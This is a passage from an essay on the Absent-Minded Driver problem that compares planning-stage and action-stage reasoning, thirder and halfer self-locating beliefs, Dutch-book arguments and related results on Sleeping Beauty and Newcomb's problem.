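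Dai and Perplexed came closer to agreeing after Dai distinguished the paper's recommended action from the method of finding it. On Dai's reading, the driver works out the best plan at the start and remembers it. At each intersection, he then finds all the action-optimal probabilities and picks the one that matches his plan. Perplexed accepted this as a description of what Aumann, Hart and Perry endorse.

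Each of them seems to have been partly right. Aumann, Hart and Perry clearly think the driver should carry out the best plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion paper, repeats that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. Dai's opening question, why they "failed to reach the solution", is therefore misleading, and Dai had told another reader in 2009 that their answer was also 2/3. But the remark about hard thinking supports Dai's narrower claim, because the remark makes little sense if a driver without a plan is allowed to work one out at the intersection.

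They never settled whether remembering the plan and then checking for action-optimality could do better than recomputing the plan. Perplexed conceded that recomputing works for the original driver, but suspected that it fails when the driver learns something on the way. Perplexed sketched an example in which the driver sees a restaurant's lunch menu on a billboard and turns left or right depending on whether he likes it. Either way he then comes to two identical intersections, and it is too cloudy to tell which way he is going. Dai said he would wait for the details, but the exchange ended without them.

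It is hard to see how the example could have worked. Any method the driver uses on the road gives him some mapping from what he sees and remembers to what he does, and recomputing the plan already means searching all such mappings for the best one. If he still remembers the menu at the later intersections, it is part of his input there. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board did construct a case in which the best plan isn't action-optimal, by dropping the assumption that information sets divide the decision points into separate groups. For instance, a driver might be unsure where he is at the first intersection but certain at the second. But a driver who insisted on action-optimality in such a case would give up the best plan, so the case doesn't help Perplexed.

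Perplexed had originally been thinking of games with several players, where the objection is stronger. Another commenter on that thread explained that UDT hands the decision to an agent at the planning stage. When several agents each have their own planning stage, what is best for one depends on what the others do, and the difficulties of the prisoner's dilemma return at that stage.

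## Attempts to give the probability of being at an intersection a use

Readers of Dai's driver post soon found mistakes in the reasoning that leads away from 2/3, but Dai replied that finding them wasn't the main problem. Dai wanted a general decision procedure that makes the right choices and, if possible, makes sense as an account of what to believe. UDT chooses well but never computes α, which Dai found unsatisfying as epistemology. A driver at an intersection does seem to be uncertain which one it is.

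### Counting a trip twice

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver holds α fixed while he picks a new p. One commenter let α vary with p instead, since the driver will do the same thing at both intersections. Putting α = 1/(1 + p) into his expected payoff at an intersection gives

2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p),

which is highest, at about 1.67, when p is about 0.53. But a driver who continues with probability 0.53 averages only 1.28 per trip, compared with 4/3 for the best plan.

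The commenter blamed double counting. Over 300 trips with p = 2/3, the driver earns 400 in total and reaches 500 intersections. Suppose somebody notes the trip's eventual payoff at each intersection. Every trip that pays anything goes through both intersections, so its payoff is noted twice. The notes therefore add up to 800, an average of 1.6. If the driver lowers p to 0.53, the average note rises to 1.67 even though he earns only about 383, because he also reaches only about 458 intersections.

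Yudkowsky at first hailed the commenters' answer as a success for LessWrong. The later derivation in Yudkowsky's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* (2016) ends at 2/3.

The commenter pointed out that counting per intersection is the right way to judge bets offered separately at every intersection. *The Forgetful Passenger* gives an example. A car continues with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, and its passenger can't control it or tell the intersections apart. At the start, and again at each intersection, he can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both, so a ticket loses him $5 on average. At an intersection, he is at the first one with probability 2/3, so the chance is ⅔ × ¼ + ⅓ × ½ = 1/3, and a ticket gains him $3.33 on average.

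He should refuse at the start and buy at every intersection. Half the time he buys one losing ticket, a quarter of the time he buys two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time he buys two winning ones. His average gain is ½ × (−30) + ¼ × (−60) + ¼ × 140 = $5. He buys 1.5 tickets on average, so this is an average gain of $3.33 per ticket. Here α is useful because each ticket pays separately, whereas the driver gets a single payoff at the end of his trip.

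Paying the driver at every intersection still wouldn't make 0.53 right. If he earned the trip's final payoff at each intersection he reached, he would average 2(4p − 3p²) per trip, which is highest at p = 2/3. He would prefer 0.53 only if he also had a fixed number of intersections to use up, so that ending one trip early let him start the next one sooner.

### A defence of 0.53

The philosopher Silvia Milano and the economist Andrés Perea nevertheless defend 0.53 as the rational choice for a driver on the road. They reject the assumption that he learns nothing when he reaches an intersection. Their model has three possible trips, ending at the motel, at home or in the disastrous area, and two time periods, which makes six possible situations. Before the driver sees anything, the two periods are equally likely within each trip. Seeing an intersection rules out only the situation in which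 it is the second period and he has already taken the first exit. Ordinary updating on this gives α = 1/(1 + p) and the same formula as before, which peaks at 0.53.

This treats the driver as if someone had picked a moment of his trip at random and he had then learned that it wasn't on the road to disaster. Milano and Perea acknowledge that the result is 2/3 again if he is certain, on trips that end in disaster, that it is the first period. They reject this because he would then be open to a Dutch strategy, a set of bets that he would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

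Here is an example with made-up stakes. A driver with p = 2/3 will avoid the disastrous area with probability 2/3. Suppose he still believes this at an intersection. At the start, he accepts a bet that wins him $19 if he avoids disaster and costs him $22 if he doesn't. At each intersection, he accepts another bet that costs him $10 if he avoids disaster and wins him $21 if he doesn't, because ⅓ × 21 is slightly more than ⅔ × 10. If he avoids disaster, he has made the intersection bet twice and loses 20 − 19 = $1 overall. If he doesn't, he has made it once and loses 22 − 21 = $1. Milano and Perea prove that he is safe from all such schemes exactly when his odds of avoiding disaster double at an intersection. Their updating rule doubles them, so this driver's odds go from 2:1 to 4:1 and he turns down the intersection bet.

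The proof assumes that he judges each roadside bet on its own, because he can't control whether he accepts it at the other intersection. If he instead considered accepting the bet at every intersection he reached, he would calculate ⅓ × 21 − ⅔ × 20, an expected loss of $6.33, and refuse it without changing his beliefs. Yet when Milano and Perea calculate the best p, they let him choose it for both intersections at once, and they criticize Gilboa and others for holding his choice at the other intersection fixed. If they had held that choice fixed for driving, as they do for betting, α = 1/(1 + p) would have given them p = 2/3. So the theorem is a reason to hold certain beliefs about bets, but it doesn't support p = 0.53.

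They accept the awkward consequence that a driver who must commit in advance should choose 2/3, while one who can decide on the road should choose 0.53 and earn less. They see no inconsistency in this, because the free driver has new evidence. But he knew beforehand that he would get this evidence on every trip, and acting on it lowers his average payoff.

### Halfers and thirders

The same dispute about beliefs arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with her memory of Monday erased. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings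 follow heads.

Continuing past the first intersection is like tails in Sleeping Beauty, since it leads to a second decision that the driver can't tell from the first. *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) argues that only thirders face the paradox. A halfer driver gives each whole trip the probability it had at the bar, then divides it equally among the intersections on that trip. The trip where he exits immediately keeps probability 1 − p, and the longer trips give each intersection p/2. The probabilities of the three endings haven't changed, so his expected payoff is still 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3.

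Grove and Halpern had already compared these two ways of forming beliefs in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (1997). They noticed that a driver with thirder beliefs and p = 2/3 would think 4/3 a fair price for the trip at the bar, but would refuse to sell it for that at an intersection, where he expects 1.6. With halfer beliefs, the two valuations agree. Grove and Halpern concluded that the value of a game partway through isn't well defined under absentmindedness without further assumptions.

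A halfer has to apply these beliefs consistently. Another reader of Dai's post used the halfer value α = 1 − p/2 but kept the old payoffs of 4p − 3p² from the first intersection and 4 − 3p from the second. The expected payoff is then 6p − 6.5p² + 1.5p³, which peaks at about p = 0.577. This was a mistake because, in Schwarz's calculation, a halfer who supposes that he is at the first intersection must put the chance of continuing at p/(2 − p), not p. With p = 2/3, that chance is 1/2.

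This belief is strange because the driver hasn't yet rolled the die that will send him onward two times in three, yet learning that he is at the first intersection makes him think it will do so only half the time. Beauty's beliefs are similarly odd if she follows the philosopher David Lewis, who held that learning it is Monday should raise her confidence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against this view using a case in which Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2. Ackermans derives from principles that Lewisian halfers accept that her probability falls below 1/2 when she updates on having been woken today.

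A halfer driver also needs the right decision theory. If he treats his choice at the other intersection as fixed, he has no stable choice, as Schwarz shows in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*. That post simplifies the payoffs to 1 for getting home and 0 otherwise, which makes tossing a fair coin the best plan. A halfer who expects to toss a fair coin values doing so at 1/4, but values continuing at 3/8. (The post prints 1/2, but its formula gives 3/8.) Once he decides to continue, he would rather exit.

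The philosopher Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 that, for a range of cases, thirders match the best plan if they reason causally and halfers do if they reason evidentially. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study similar pairings, using a kind of halfer who sticks to 1/2 even on learning that it is Monday. For the driver, the combinations come out like this:

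| Beliefs | If his choice here tells him what he does at both | If he treats the other intersection as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 0.53 | 2/3 |
| Halfer | 2/3 | no stable choice |

The table explains the double counting. Thirder beliefs give extra weight to trips with two intersections, and evidential reasoning credits a single choice with its effects at both, so a driver should use only one of them. Combining halfer beliefs with evidential reasoning is less reliable than the thirder's alternative, though. Vincent Conitzer, in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), shows that evidential reasoners can lose money for certain when two situations look different but mirror each other, so that a choice in one is evidence about the choice in the other.

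Beauty can also avoid the conflict by changing what she maximizes. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), she maximizes the growth rate of her wealth, and her strategy is then the same before and during the experiment. This approach doesn't transfer directly to the driver, because his choices affect how many intersections he reaches, while Beauty's bets don't affect how often she wakes.

### What causal reasoning can recover

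Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, generalized the thirder's pairing to agents that see one of several possible observations and remember nothing else. Taylor proved that every policy UDT would choose is also consistent with causal decision theory and thirder probabilities. As with action-optimality, this is because a small change to the policy has effects wherever the agent makes a given observation, and thirder probabilities weight those effects by how often the agent gets there.

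As on the road with three intersections, a worse policy can pass the test too. Suppose the payoffs are 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second exit and 2 at the motel. The driver should always continue. But if his policy is always to exit, he knows that he is at the first intersection. If he continued just this once, he would exit at the second intersection and get 0 instead of 1, so causal reasoning gives him no reason to abandon the worse policy.

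Taylor still wanted such a test because it might lead to faster algorithms. Dai's advice to recompute the best plan assumes that the driver is able to find it. That is easy with two intersections, where he only has to maximize 4p − 3p². But according to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, maximizing any polynomial over a region of probabilities can be written as a decision problem of this sort, so the general task is as hard as that. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, note that one-player problems with imperfect recall are NP-hard even without absentmindedness, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all of them. Checking one decision point at a time is a natural way to look for improvements, and α provides the weights. This seems to me-

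though none of these papers puts it this way-the most practical use anyone has found for α.

Taylor's proof covers Newcomb's problem only if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take it alone. Causal reasoners take both boxes, since their choice can't change what is in the closed box. But suppose the prediction came from a simulation, and you think there is an even chance that you are in it. Taking only the closed box is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

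Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that this trick also works when others merely resemble or predict you, if you can model them as sampling your action a fixed number of times and responding to the results. The best policy is then always among those that a causal reasoner with thirder beliefs would accept. They also give a rule that needs no simulations, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", which extends the result to any smooth dependence on your policy.

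One of their examples shows a drawback of this. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other by staying silent. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first decision when she makes the second, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Her chance of cooperating depends on Dorothea's in a complicated way, but Dorothea can model it by supposing that Theodora simulates her three times at each awakening and usually follows the majority. Dorothea should then believe with probability 6/7 that she is one of the simulations. With that belief, causal reasoning allows her to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is the best policy. It also allows her never to cooperate, or to cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy.

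If somebody's behaviour jumps as your policy changes, then in some cases a causal reasoner won't accept the best policy under any reasonable theory of self-locating belief. The method also requires that actions at different times be independent draws, and it meets only half of Dai's challenge. If Theodora is just a similar person, 6/7 is hard to defend as a belief about the world, and its main merit is that it leads to an acceptable choice.

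### Doing without the probability

dadadarren takes the opposite view, that "I am at the first intersection" has no valid probability. On this account, you can only understand "here" from your own perspective, so there is no set of places from which you could count as a random draw. A later commenter on Dai's post reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. An event has to be clearly true or false on every run of an experiment, and "I'm at the first intersection and not the second" isn't, because on some trips the driver is at both. "I'm at one of the intersections" is true on every trip, so he learns nothing from it and keeps his plan.

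This gets the driver home as often as UDT does, but it doesn't explain the double counting. A reader called JBlack replaced the forgetful driver with several people who reason alike and are assigned to the intersections by lottery. The probability of being at a given intersection is then an ordinary lottery chance, which dadadarren accepts, but the mathematics is the same and averaging over decisions is still the wrong goal. JBlack concluded that self-locating probabilities can be valid and that the driver was misapplying them. The example of the passenger's tickets supports this conclusion. You could value the tickets by counting expected visits to each intersection without calling the results probabilities, but the numbers would be the same.

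Armstrong (2011) sets aside which probabilities are valid and considers how to act. In anthropic decision theory, an agent works out how its decision is linked to those of other agents, or of itself at other times, and picks the decision with the best overall result. Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total profit, buying at price x earns her an expected ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), so she should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar, like a thirder. If she cares about her average profit per awakening, she should pay only up to 1/2, like a halfer. She doesn't need a probability that it is Monday, but she does need to specify how she values profits across awakenings. Armstrong presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains and doesn't claim it is the ideal decision theory.
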